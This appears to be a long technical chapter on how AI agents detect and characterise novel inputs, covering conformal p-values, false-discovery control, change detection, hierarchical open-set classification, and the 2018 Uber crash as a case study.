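If the new input is familiar, the probability of an alarm is at most α. A familiar input's score is one of 100 from the same source and is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five. This holds for any score and any distribution of data. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so random scores would satisfy it too, but they would catch only 5% of novelties. It therefore does not contradict the proof by Fang and colleagues that no method can learn to detect every kind of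 novelty. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean that the face has a 4% chance of being familiar, since that chance also depends on how often strangers come in.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration examples and the new familiar input would make no statistical difference. Reusing training pictures for calibration breaks this assumption, because a model usually gives them lower scores than fresh pictures of the same people, and the false alarm rate then exceeds α. Dimmer lamps also break it. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) warn in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that readings taken over time or across space often violate it, because their order or location carries information.

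The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets that the designers might have collected, but the robot has only one. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use an earlier result to show how much the actual false alarm rate varies between calibration sets. With n calibration examples and a target rate of α, the actual rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 100 examples and α = 10%, it has about a 5.5% chance of exceeding 15%. Bates and colleagues therefore propose enlarging the p-values so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, they are valid for the calibration set actually in use. With 1,000 examples, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The agent will miss more novelties as a result.

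### Several inputs at once

The more inputs an agent examines, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm by chance. In a made-up example, the robot has 999 calibration examples and sees six things in the lobby at once. The table lists their p-values in order, with the limit each must meet under three rules.

| Rank k | p-value | Uncorrected limit | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
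|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 |
| Flagged | | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The uncorrected rule flags four of the six inputs. If all six were familiar and their p-values independent, it would raise at least one false alarm 26% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it flags only one input.

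The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of m p-values is at most kα/m, then flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Here it flags three, and the fourth p-value is just above its limit. The procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, counting a batch with no alarms as zero. In the opening example, 98% of the alarms were false.

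The correction cannot improve the underlying score, however. For the agent in that example to raise 9.5 true alarms and only half a false one, only about one in 20,000 familiar inputs can trigger an alarm. A detector that needs a 5% false alarm rate to catch 95% of novelties will probably catch far fewer at that threshold.

A small calibration set may make alarms impossible. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), and the Bonferroni limit for six inputs at α = 0.05 is 0.05/6 = 1/120, so the agent needs at least 119 calibration examples. With 118, the smallest possible p-value is 1/119, which is above the limit, so no input could raise an alarm, however unfamiliar. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives the corresponding condition for Benjamini-Hochberg, which can flag r inputs out of m only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ rα/m. Flagging one novelty among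 six again requires 119 examples, but flagging three requires only 39. To flag exactly the ten novelties among 10,000 inputs, the agent would need 19,999.

The p-values also all depend on the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, every p-value comes out too small. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main challenge in testing many inputs. Bates and colleagues showed that it invalidates Fisher's combination test, an older method that adds up −2 log p over a batch to test whether it contains any novelty. In large samples with three times as many inputs as calibration examples, the test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg remains valid because familiar inputs' p-values tend to err in the same direction, and the procedure tolerates this form of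 dependence.

Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the method on Shuttle, a standard test collection, using 1,000 calibration examples and a target false discovery rate of 20%. The detector found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false, which is within the target. This was a single run on anomalies that are evidently easy to separate, so the detection rate is much less likely to carry over to other data than the share of false alarms.

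The false discovery rate is an average over many batches, and the share of false alarms in one batch can be much higher. An operator who loosens the limit after seeing too few alarms also loses the guarantee. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) point out both problems in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* and calculate an upper bound on the actual share of false alarms. The bound holds for every possible limit at once, with a chosen probability such as 90%, so the operator may choose the limit after looking at the results. Song and colleagues can calculate it because the ranks of familiar inputs among the calibration examples have the same distribution whatever the data are. They simulate these ranks with random numbers to estimate how many familiar inputs could plausibly fall below each limit.

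None of this helps if familiar inputs have changed since calibration. The robot can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble current conditions, but Hennhöfer and Preisach show that this effectively shrinks the calibration set. In a constructed example, the robot has 199 calibration pictures, nine of them taken at night. If at night it gives those nine full weight and the others none, the smallest possible p-value rises from 1/200 to 1/10, so no unfamiliar input can trigger an alarm at the 5% limit. Adding random noise to the p-values removes this minimum but makes some detections depend on chance. Hennhöfer and Preisach instead fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores. This produced detections in cases where the standard method produced none, but it replaces the exact guarantee with one that holds only approximately for large samples.

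Local comparison may also help with contextual novelties, such as the deer in the city street. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) develops localised p-values for conditional novelties and proves that they are valid for finite calibration sets.

### One odd reading or a lasting change

A stranger may appear in a single picture, but a slippery floor produces a long series of slightly odd readings. Because none of them needs to be alarming by itself, the agent has to add up evidence over time to detect that the floor is slippery.

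One method is to bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The capital starts at 1, and each reading multiplies it by εp^(ε−1), where p is the reading's p-value and ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the factor averages 1. The probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the agent keeps watching.

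In a constructed example, one very odd reading with p = 0.001 multiplies the capital by 15.8, well short of the alarm threshold of 100, and each ordinary reading afterwards typically shrinks the capital by about 18%. Mildly odd readings with p = 0.04 each multiply the capital by 2.5, so a run of them brings it to 98 after five readings and 244 after six. The agent raises an alarm at the sixth, although none of the readings would have triggered an alarm under a 1% limit on individual p-values. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach note that the 1% bound is exact only if each p-value is valid given all the earlier ones, which a fixed calibration set does not ensure.

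The older cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), introduced by Page in 1954, needs no p-values. It keeps a running total g of how far each reading e_t exceeds its familiar average ν plus some slack k:

g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + e_t − ν − k)

Suppose the average reading is 1, the slack is 0.5 and the agent raises an alarm when g reaches 4. A single reading of 4 lifts g from 0 to 2.5, and five readings of 1 bring it back to 0. If readings instead rise to 2.5 and stay there, each one adds 1 to g, and the fourth triggers the alarm. Doubling the threshold to 8 makes false alarms rarer but delays this alarm until the eighth reading.

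This trade-off between delay and false alarms is unavoidable. Suppose the designers require an average of at least T steps before a false alarm. By a classical result, which *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) applies to agents that learn by trial and error, the delay of a CUSUM test is then roughly log T / I, where I measures how strongly each observation separates the changed world from the familiar one. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds about 2.3/I steps to the delay, which is small for a drastic change and large for a subtle one. The agent can also influence I through its actions, as when a robot detects a slippery floor sooner by moving than by standing still.

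In practice, designers rarely know I. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) runs CUSUM on familiar data kept out of training and chooses the threshold that gives the desired false alarm rate. A single threshold may be too crude if familiar behaviour varies. For vehicle path prediction, *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a separate threshold for each mode of operation and reports shorter detection delays than with one global threshold, at the same or lower false alarm rates.

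Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) show in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a detector can score well and still be slow to raise the alarm. They compared eight detectors on a simulated moon landing, injecting nine kinds of fault one-third of the way through each run. The table gives results for three of the detectors, averaged over all the faults. AUROC here compares faulty runs with normal ones at the same moment, and a detector that never fires gets the maximum delay of 334 steps.

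| Detector | AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of a learned model of the dynamics | 0.874 | 272 |
| Statistics of recent readings (averages, slopes and so on) | 0.839 | 49 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 |

The prediction-error detector had the best AUROC but the longest average delay of the eight detectors. Its threshold was the highest score on familiar data held out of training, the strictest threshold that such data can support. Faulty readings often scored higher than normal ones from the same moment but stayed below the threshold. A lower threshold would have raised alarms sooner but also produced more false ones. CUSUM did no better than chance on AUROC, even though it is designed to detect lasting changes. It adds up a statistic chosen by its designers, so the fault may lie in that statistic rather than the method. Mittag and colleagues tested one trained agent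 in one game, with 20 runs per fault, and present the results more as a demonstration of their benchmark than as a ranking of methods.

### The Weibull CartPole agent

*Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that combines thresholds for single readings with evidence over time. The 2021 framework by Boult and others had defined novelty using thresholds but had not explained how to set them. The agent balances a pole on a cart that can move in four directions, while balls fly around the arena and sometimes hit the cart.

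A threshold depends on the most extreme familiar values, but a Gaussian fitted to all the data mainly describes the ordinary ones. Extreme value theory models the extremes directly. The maximum of many values, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distribution, much as the average of many values tends towards a bell curve. Boult and colleagues used the Weibull family, which suits bounded quantities such as distances.

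Their agent tracks 64 quantities, including positions, speeds and errors in its own predictions. For each one, they fitted a Weibull distribution to the 100 most extreme values from 3,000 normal runs. At every step, the agent uses these distributions to calculate how extreme each quantity is and adds up the 64 probabilities. The sum from a single step was too noisy to base an alarm on, partly because collisions are rare in the training data and produce unusual readings even in a normal world. The agent therefore compares the spread of these sums over a whole episode with their spread in normal episodes, and accumulates the difference from one episode to the next.

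A separate team designed the novelties and kept them secret. The agent detected every change to the balls themselves, such as their size or number, after an average of 3.8 episodes, and every change to how they moved after an average of 8.6. It raised no false alarms. An otherwise identical agent with Gaussian distributions raised false alarms in 28% of trials for the first type of change and 23% for the second. When the Gaussian agent did detect the novelty, it was faster, taking 2.7 and 4.9 episodes, but an agent that raises alarms easily will also tend to raise them sooner.

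The Weibull agent missed almost all novelties of two other kinds, detecting 3% of changed relations, such as a tilted floor, and 1% of changed interactions between the balls. Boult and colleagues classify these as nuisance novelties because the agent balanced the pole about as well as before. They nevertheless claim in their abstract that the system "detects many nuisance novelties". They may be referring to the changed balls, since the agent's performance stayed within its normal range in 93% of those trials. The results support the narrower conclusion that the agent detected the two kinds of change that its measurements captured well. The effects of a tilted floor were probably smaller than the noise in the agent's predictions, and the agent pooled the data from all the balls, which hid any coordination between them.

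### Brief glimpses: NovelCraft

Accumulating evidence works best if the novelty stays in view. In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) recorded an agent as it gathered materials and built a pogo stick in a modified version of the video game Minecraft. They added new objects, such as a jukebox, to some episodes, but the novelty is visible in only about a quarter of the frames in a typical novel episode. If a novelty with p = 0.04 is visible in every frame, the betting method raises an alarm at the sixth. If it is visible only in every fourth frame, the ordinary frames in between cancel much of the gain, and the alarm typically takes about 50 frames, roughly the length of an episode.

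Judging each frame separately worked poorly. When the threshold was strict enough for 80% of alarms to be real, the best of the five image detectors tested caught only 2.9% of the novel frames. When it was loose enough to catch 95% of the novel frames, the best detector also flagged 78% of the familiar ones. The detector with the highest AUROC was not the best in either case, so designers should compare detectors at the threshold they intend to use.

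Feeney and colleagues then judged whole episodes by their highest-scoring frame, using only novelties that affect the game. This rule can catch a novelty that shows clearly in only one frame, but one unusual frame can also cause a false alarm. The table shows results at two thresholds for their combined detector, which uses both the images and the game's own record of objects and positions.

| | Threshold that catches 95% of novel episodes | Threshold at which 95% of alarms are real |
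|---|---|---|
| Novel episodes caught | 95% | 75% |
| Familiar episodes flagged | 66% | 22% |
| Average delay in frames | 6.9 | 12.7 |

The stricter threshold cut false alarms by two-thirds, but nearly doubled the delay and missed a quarter of the novel episodes. The figure of 95% real alarms depends on how common novel episodes were in the test data. The published rates imply that they made up about 85% of it. If they made up only 1%, about 3% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

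## Describing a new object by what it resembles

An alarm indicates only that the greeting robot has met something unknown, which is not enough to decide whether to ask for a name or call an employee. The next step in SOLA is characterisation, in which the agent describes what it has met. Liu and colleagues allow this description to include how unsure the agent is. A more detailed description allows a more precise response but gives the agent more chances to be wrong.

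### The nearest known class

An agent with a distance-based detector can describe a new object without extra computation. The detector has already measured how badly the input fits each known class, so the agent can report the closest one. If the unfamiliar animal in the lobby is closest to the dogs that the robot has learned, the robot reports "like a dog". Liu and colleagues suggest that a car could then react as it would to a dog on the road.

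An agent that describes a new object by its nearest known class should also report the distance, because some class is always nearest even when none is close. The nearest class can also be far too specific. A robot that knows 200 guests will describe David, whom it hasn't met, as resembling whichever guest looks most like him. This may be true, but it would be more useful to report that he is a person.

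### The nearest known category

*Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (2018) proposed arranging the known classes in a tree, with beagles and collies under "dog" and dogs under "animal", and placing a novel input in the most specific category that still fits. An unknown breed is described as a dog of no known breed. Two different unknown breeds get the same description, because nothing in the tree distinguishes them.

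Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025), in *ProHOC*, give the example of a car trained to recognise bicycles, electric scooters and mopeds that encounters a unicycle. "Slow-moving vehicle" is a more useful answer than "bicycle" or "unknown". Their method trains a separate network for each level of a tree of classes, using only known classes. With dogs, for example, the upper-level networks tend to rely on features that all dogs share, so they can still classify a new breed as a dog with high confidence when the breed network's confidence is low.

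ProHOC turns this hesitation into a probability. For a category c, let p(y) be the probability that the network one level down gives to each known child y, and let H be the entropy of those probabilities after rescaling them to add up to one. Entropy is high when several children are about equally likely. Then

s = H + 1 − Σ p(y)

p(new | c) = s / (s + Σ p(y))

In a constructed example, the upper network gives an animal a 97% probability of being a dog and 3% of being a cat. The breed network gives 40% to beagle, 40% to collie and 20% to the cat breeds. H is ln 2, or 0.69, so s is 0.69 + 0.20 = 0.89, and the probability of a new breed, given that the animal is a dog, is 0.89/(0.89 + 0.80) = 53%. Multiplying by 97% gives 51% for a new breed of dog and 23% each for beagle and collie. If the picture were clearly of a beagle, and the breed network gave 98% to beagle, 1% to collie and 1% to the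 cat breeds, the probability of a new breed, given that the animal is a dog, would be 6%.

Wallin and colleagues tested ProHOC on three image datasets with some classes removed. The table compares it with a classifier that always names a known class and with a 2023 method by Linderman and others. The last column shows how well ProHOC's networks could do if given the correct answer's depth in the tree. Each cell gives the percentage correct for known classes, then for new ones, with every class counting equally.

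| Collection | Known classes only | Linderman and others | ProHOC | Level given in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species (iNaturalist19) | 72.4 / 0 | 68.1 / 8.4 | 57.7 / 35.6 | 72.4 / 75.9 |
| Everyday objects and animals | 79.7 / 0 | 76.8 / 7.8 | 62.5 / 30.3 | 79.7 / 72.5 |
| Aircraft | 84.7 / 0 | 77.9 / 14.4 | 78.0 / 22.7 | 84.7 / 67.6 |

ProHOC places new species correctly about four times as often as the older method, even though Wallin and colleagues tuned the older method's thresholds on the test data. ProHOC is still wrong about two-thirds of the time. Judging by the last column, the networks usually recognise the right category and mainly have trouble deciding where to stop.

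The improvement also lowers accuracy on known species, from 72.4% to 57.7%. A blurred picture of a familiar species makes the lowest network's prediction uncertain, much as a new species does. These errors are often mild, because the answer for a known finch may be "some kind of finch". On average, ProHOC's answers for known species are slightly closer to the truth than those of the classifier that always names a species, at 0.78 steps away in the tree compared with 0.85.

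In their follow-up, *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026) examined all the pictures that a trained ProHOC model had placed on a category instead of a species. The category was exactly right or too general for 59.2% of them. For the other 40.8%, it was too specific or on the wrong branch, which is worse for an agent because it will act on false details.

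In the same work, Wallin and colleagues also let a model learn from its own labels for unlabelled pictures. Correct labels mostly came early in training, and later the model began to assign new species to increasingly specific categories. They therefore stopped accepting labels for a category after the first wave. With 20 labelled pictures per species, the average error was 0.69 steps, about the same as the 0.71 with every label and no unlabelled pictures. But the unlabelled pictures included the same new species as the test, so the result is little evidence of how the model would handle species it has never seen, even without labels.

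All these methods require a tree that groups things by how they look. Wallin and colleagues had to rearrange one of their trees, which originally put computer keyboards nine steps away from laptops. Grouping by appearance conflicts with their own example, "slow-moving vehicle", which groups things by how a car should treat them. The two groupings agree on a unicycle, because it looks enough like a bicycle, but they may disagree on a horse-drawn cart.

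### New objects that resemble each other

An agent can also compare unknown objects with one another. If the robot has seen three unfamiliar machines of the same kind this week, it can apply what it learned from the first to the third. Researchers call this category discovery. He, Liu and Han (2025) define it in *Category Discovery* as using labelled data from seen classes to sort unlabelled data that include unseen ones.

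*A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020) describes how this could work inside an agent. A detector picks out unknown inputs, and a manager stores the useful ones in a buffer and discards the rest. Once the buffer holds enough inputs, a discovery module groups similar ones. The manager then checks the quality of each group and accepts it as a new class, returns it to the buffer or drops it. The groups have no names, so a human or another source must supply them later.

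The usual test of the method on birds uses 200 species. According to *Multi-Modal Representation Learning via Semi-Supervised Rate Reduction for Generalized Category Discovery* (2026), the model receives about 1,500 labelled pictures of 100 species and 4,500 unlabelled pictures of all 200. It sorts the unlabelled pictures into groups, which evaluators match to the true species in whichever way gives the highest score. In *SEAL*'s comparison (2025), a simple clustering method sorted 34.3% of the unlabelled pictures correctly, a 2022 method 51.3% and the best 2023 method 65.7%. *Identifying Latent Concepts and Structures for Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) reports up to 79.8%. Some of the gain may come from better image encoders, which He and colleagues found to help.

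An agent rarely has all the pictures in advance. *Virtual Category-Guided Continual Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) presents the birds in five successive sessions after initial training. Its method sorted 44.4% of pictures of new species correctly in the first session and 39.4% in the last. In the last session, an older method, MetaGCD, sorted 46.4% of pictures of new species correctly but only 50.0% of pictures of old ones, compared with 78.3% for the newer method. Bird species are an unusually hard case, and on a collection of 100 more varied classes the newer method averaged 66.1% for new classes.

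The task is harder still when the pictures arrive in small batches and are of poor quality. *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) tested this with CUB-C, a corrupted version of the bird collection. With the smallest of three image encoders, its method identified 15.1% of new species. A stronger encoder added 13.9 percentage points, which would bring the figure to about 29%. Stronger encoders helped the competing methods recognise known species, but not discover new ones. Groups formed under such conditions are too unreliable to be an agent's only description of a new object.

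Most of these tests also show one main object per picture, whereas a robot in a lobby must first find the objects. Joseph and others named this problem open-world object detection in 2021. A detector has to draw a box around each known object, mark other objects as "unknown" and learn their classes once someone labels them. In the training pictures, annotators draw boxes only around known classes, so an unlabelled trolley counts as background, and ordinary training teaches the detector to ignore objects it should mark as unknown. To reduce this effect, Joseph and others trained the detector to mark as unknown regions that strongly resemble objects but overlap no labelled box.

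Newer open-vocabulary detectors search a picture for anything that matches a phrase, such as "luggage trolley". They don't need labelled boxes for a class to find it, but someone must first supply the phrase, and no list can cover every unfamiliar object in advance. In category discovery, scenes with several objects are still an open problem according to He and colleagues, as is estimating the number of new classes.

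### Attributes and affordances

Some descriptions don't require classifying the object. Liu and colleagues point out that a car approaching an unknown object mainly has to determine whether the object is moving, and if so, in which direction and how fast. Sensors can measure size, position and speed directly, even when the object is unfamiliar.

Ten yes-or-no attributes can be combined into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descriptions, including some that fit no known class. But recognising attributes such as "alive" or "made of glass" usually depends on a recogniser trained on familiar objects. That recogniser may fail on unfamiliar objects for the same reasons a classifier does.

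An affordance is something an agent can do with an object, such as push it, lift it or sit on it. Liu and colleagues cite work by Kasaei and others in which a person teaches a robot to recognise new objects and their affordance categories. Affordances bear more directly on the choice of response than most attributes do, but they also depend on the agent, since a porter can lift a suitcase that the greeting robot can only push.

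An agent can rarely determine an object's affordances from its appearance alone. An unfamiliar luggage trolley has wheels, so it looks easy to push, but its brake may be on. A robot could check by pushing it gently. Liu and colleagues expect that agents will often act on a first description and revise it after seeing the result.

### Free description by a vision-language model

A vision-language model can produce the most detailed description. For example, it might describe the delivery robot in the lobby as "a knee-high white machine on six wheels, with a flag and a locked lid, waiting by the lift". This description covers the object's type, attributes and possible purpose, and the designers did not have to choose the categories beforehand.

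The agent still has to act on the description, and a fluent paragraph may omit the one fact that matters, such as that the machine has started to roll. The model can also be wrong about what is in front of it, as the OODBench results showed for objects that fitted the scene badly. Newer models probably do better, but a designer should still check statements about position and movement against sensor readings. Asking the model a few specific questions also seems safer than searching a free description for the answers.

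### Working backward from the responses

Liu and colleagues observe that most applications have a finite set of responses, which makes those questions easier to choose. A car can slow down, stop or swerve, and its designers can work backward from these responses to the features that the agent must detect.

Let c(x) be the description of an object x, and let r*(x) be the best response to that object. The description is detailed enough if c(x) = c(x′) implies r*(x) = r*(x′), so that no two objects with the same description need different responses. The agent does not need any further detail to choose a response, although more detail may help it learn.

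In a constructed example, a car can carry on, slow down, swerve or stop. Four questions are enough to choose between these:

1. Would hitting the object do harm? If not, carry on.
2. Will the object be in the car's path when the car arrives? If not, carry on.
3. Would slowing down give it time to leave? If so, slow down.
4. Is there free space beside it? If so, swerve, and otherwise stop.

Knowing the object's class can help the car answer these questions, since dogs move and bollards do not, but none of them is about the class itself. The car can often answer the second and third from measured positions alone.

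This method depends on a complete list of responses. When the lobby becomes a polling station, the robot's questions about luggage and animals help it choose between asking for a name, calling an employee and doing nothing. But voters need directions to the ballot box. Giving directions is not on the list, and the robot cannot discover this gap from any description built for the old list.

### The Uber crash of 2018

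A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when how an agent expects an object to move depends on what it calls the object. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour towards a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour, and she died at the scene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's decisions from its recorded data.

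The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted the object's path from a typical goal for its class and from its tracking history, the record of where it had been. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal, so it treated the object as standing still.

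Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and predicted the path as if the object had just appeared. The table shows the results.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Along the left lane and standing still, alternating |
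| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected the woman throughout, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it kept her in one class long enough to build up some history, it predicted her path from that history and an assumed goal of following the lane. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

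By then, the car could no longer steer around her. The software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently, because its design did not allow hard braking merely to soften a collision. The operator, who had been looking down at her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

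Losing the history may have kept the car from stopping in time. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and the rate of increase in braking to 5 m/s³. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact and still roughly 50 metres away at 2.6 seconds. If the software had predicted the crossing at either point, the car could probably have stopped in time without an emergency manoeuvre.

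Keeping the history might not have been enough, since the software could still have assumed that a bicycle would follow its lane. The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019). The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could use their speed to predict a crossing if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changed. The NTSB also attributed the crash to the distracted operator and to Uber's poor supervision and safety culture, so the classification problem was only one of several causes.

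The woman was a contextual novelty, since the software could recognise both people and bicycles but had no model of someone pushing a bicycle across the middle of a road. Detection worked in that the software classified her as unknown several times. The failure came afterwards, when the software treated her as stationary because she was labelled "other". This was the least cautious assumption it could have made about an unknown object beside its lane.

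### When similar things need different responses

Most of the methods above assume that similar things call for similar responses. If x resembles x′, they assume that using the best response for x′ on x causes little regret (the loss compared with the best possible action). Whether that is true depends on what the agent compares.

In a constructed example, a car knows plastic bags and concrete blocks and meets a sack of cement that has fallen from a lorry.

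| Object | Appearance | Weight | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag (known) | White and crumpled | 10 g | Drive on |
| Concrete block (known) | Grey and square | 20 kg | Swerve or stop |
| Cement sack (new) | White and crumpled | 25 kg | Swerve or stop |

The sack looks most like the bag, but the danger it poses is closest to that of the block. A better camera would not necessarily help, because the difference that matters is weight. The agent needs evidence of weight, such as whether the object moves in the draught of a passing lorry.

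The Uber crash shows a less obvious failure. The woman resembled a bicycle because she was pushing one, but it was a mistake to infer that she would move as bicycles usually do. Similarity in one property justifies an inference about another only if the two normally go together, and they are least likely to do so in unusual situations. Liu and colleagues warn that transferring knowledge without a good characterisation can do harm, which they call negative transfer. In one of their examples, a car that has driven safely over many shiny black surfaces then slips on one.

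The assumption is more reliable when the comparison uses the properties that determine the response, and when the best response changes gradually with them. If slowing down is the right response to a 30 kg dog, a car that does the same for a 35 kg one will be nearly right. The assumption is unreliable where a small difference reverses the right action, as with an edible mushroom and a poisonous relative. In a tree of species, these two may be only two steps apart, as close as two harmless finches. The scores for ProHOC count every step equally, so they don't measure whether its descriptions would lead to good responses.

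### Stating doubt

An agent can limit the damage by stating how sure it is, but it has to choose a claim for which its confidence is reliable. Wallin and colleagues (2026) found that when ProHOC predicted something new, its confidence in the exact category did not correlate with its accuracy. They then added up the probabilities of a category and everything below it, and found that high confidence in this total did go with high accuracy. In the earlier example, the robot is only 51% sure that it sees a new kind of dog, but 97% sure that it sees a dog of some kind, known or new. It can therefore report "a dog, breed uncertain". Wallin and colleagues used a 95% threshold on this total to choose training labels, and an agent could use the same rule to choose how specific its descriptions should be.

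The robot can also add the probabilities of all the descriptions that call for the same response. If it should call an employee for any dog, it can be 97% sure of the response while remaining unsure of the breed. If it gives an object on the road an 80% probability of being a bag and a 20% probability of being something solid, the two descriptions call for different responses, so it should look for evidence that distinguishes them or, if there is no time, use its default response.

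An agent also needs a way to report that something resembles nothing it knows. ProHOC can do this by placing an object at the top of the tree. A version trained on aircraft correctly placed 78.2% of pictures of office objects there, while its accuracy on aircraft, averaged over known and new types, fell from 50.3% to 47.1%. Office objects look very different from aircraft, so they are a fairly easy test.

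These probabilities cannot reflect differences that the agent's features do not capture. If the cement sack and the plastic bag look the same on camera, the agent may be 99% sure that the sack is a plastic bag. Designers can guard against this only by deciding beforehand which hidden properties, such as weight, the agent must check before it relies on a resemblance.

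## Working out what has changed in the environment, including several changes at once

The cement sack and the woman with the bicycle were visible, but some changes are not. A freshly waxed floor may look exactly as it did before, and a new house rule has no appearance. An agent notices such changes only because its predictions start to fail. It then has to describe the novelty as a change to its model of the world, by working out which rule, number or expectation no longer holds.

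### From a failed prediction to a repaired model

Most systems that work out what has changed in the environment follow the same five steps. In a hypothetical example, the greeting robot's model predicts that each "forward" command will move it one metre.

1. Predict. The robot issues ten commands and expects to end up 10 metres away.
2. Compare. It has moved only 8 metres, and its usual error is a few centimetres.
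3. List candidate changes. The floor may be slippery, the motor may be weak, or the distance sensor may read low.
4. Test. On the carpet by the lifts, the robot moves a full metre per command, which points to the floor.
5. Repair. The robot changes the number for the grip of the lobby floor from 1 to 0.8 and leaves the rest of its model alone.

The third step limits the others, because the robot can't test or repair a change that it never lists.

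### Loaded dice in Monopoly

Monopoly was one of the test games in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that chooses its moves by looking one step ahead and estimating the value of the resulting position. Part of that value is the rent the agent expects to collect over the next five turns minus the rent it expects to pay. Expected rent depends on how likely each player is to land on each square, and therefore on the dice.

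The agent works out the number of dice and sides from the rolls it sees. For the probability of each face, it starts from a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible way of loading a die. It then takes the loading that is most probable given the rolls so far. If a die has K faces and face i has come up n_i times in N rolls, the estimate is

p_i = (n_i + α_i − 1) / (N + Σ_j α_j − K)

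The numbers α_i describe the agent's beliefs before the first roll. Each α_i has the same effect as α_i − 1 imaginary rolls of face i. In a constructed example, the die is loaded towards six and every α_i is 11, which is equivalent to ten imaginary rolls of each face.

| | Sixes seen | Each other face seen | Estimate for a six | Estimate for each other face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rolls | 0 | 0 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
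| After 60 rolls | 25 | 7 | 29.2% | 14.2% |
| After 600 rolls | 250 | 70 | 39.4% | 12.1% |

Sixes make up 41.7% of the rolls in both cases, but the imaginary rolls keep the estimate lower until there is more evidence. If the other die is fair, the estimated probability of a double six rises from 2.8% to 4.9% after the first 60 rolls. For a property 12 squares ahead with a rent of $1,000, this raises the expected rent on the next roll from $28 to $49. An agent that only counted sevens would never detect the loaded die, because whatever the first die shows, exactly one face of the fair die makes the total seven, so the probability of a seven stays at one in six.

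The agent can't decide whether to raise an alarm from the estimate alone. Fourteen sixes in 60 rolls would increase the estimate to 20%, but a fair die produces at least that many about 12% of the time. The agent still needs a threshold like those used for other novelty scores.

An independent team tested the agent in trials of 100 games against three simple opponents. During each trial, the team added one hidden novelty, which stayed in place for the remaining games. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm before the novelty appeared. Without novelties, the agent won 76.5% of its games. The table shows the results for the novelties that the testers rated hard, with the best rival's figure in brackets.

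| Hard novelties | Trials with correct detection | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| New classes of object or action | 48% (24%) | 28.9% (43.2%) |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | 75% (20%) | 61.5% (46.2%) |
| Changed representation, such as moved properties | 32% (20%) | 81.6% (67.7%) |

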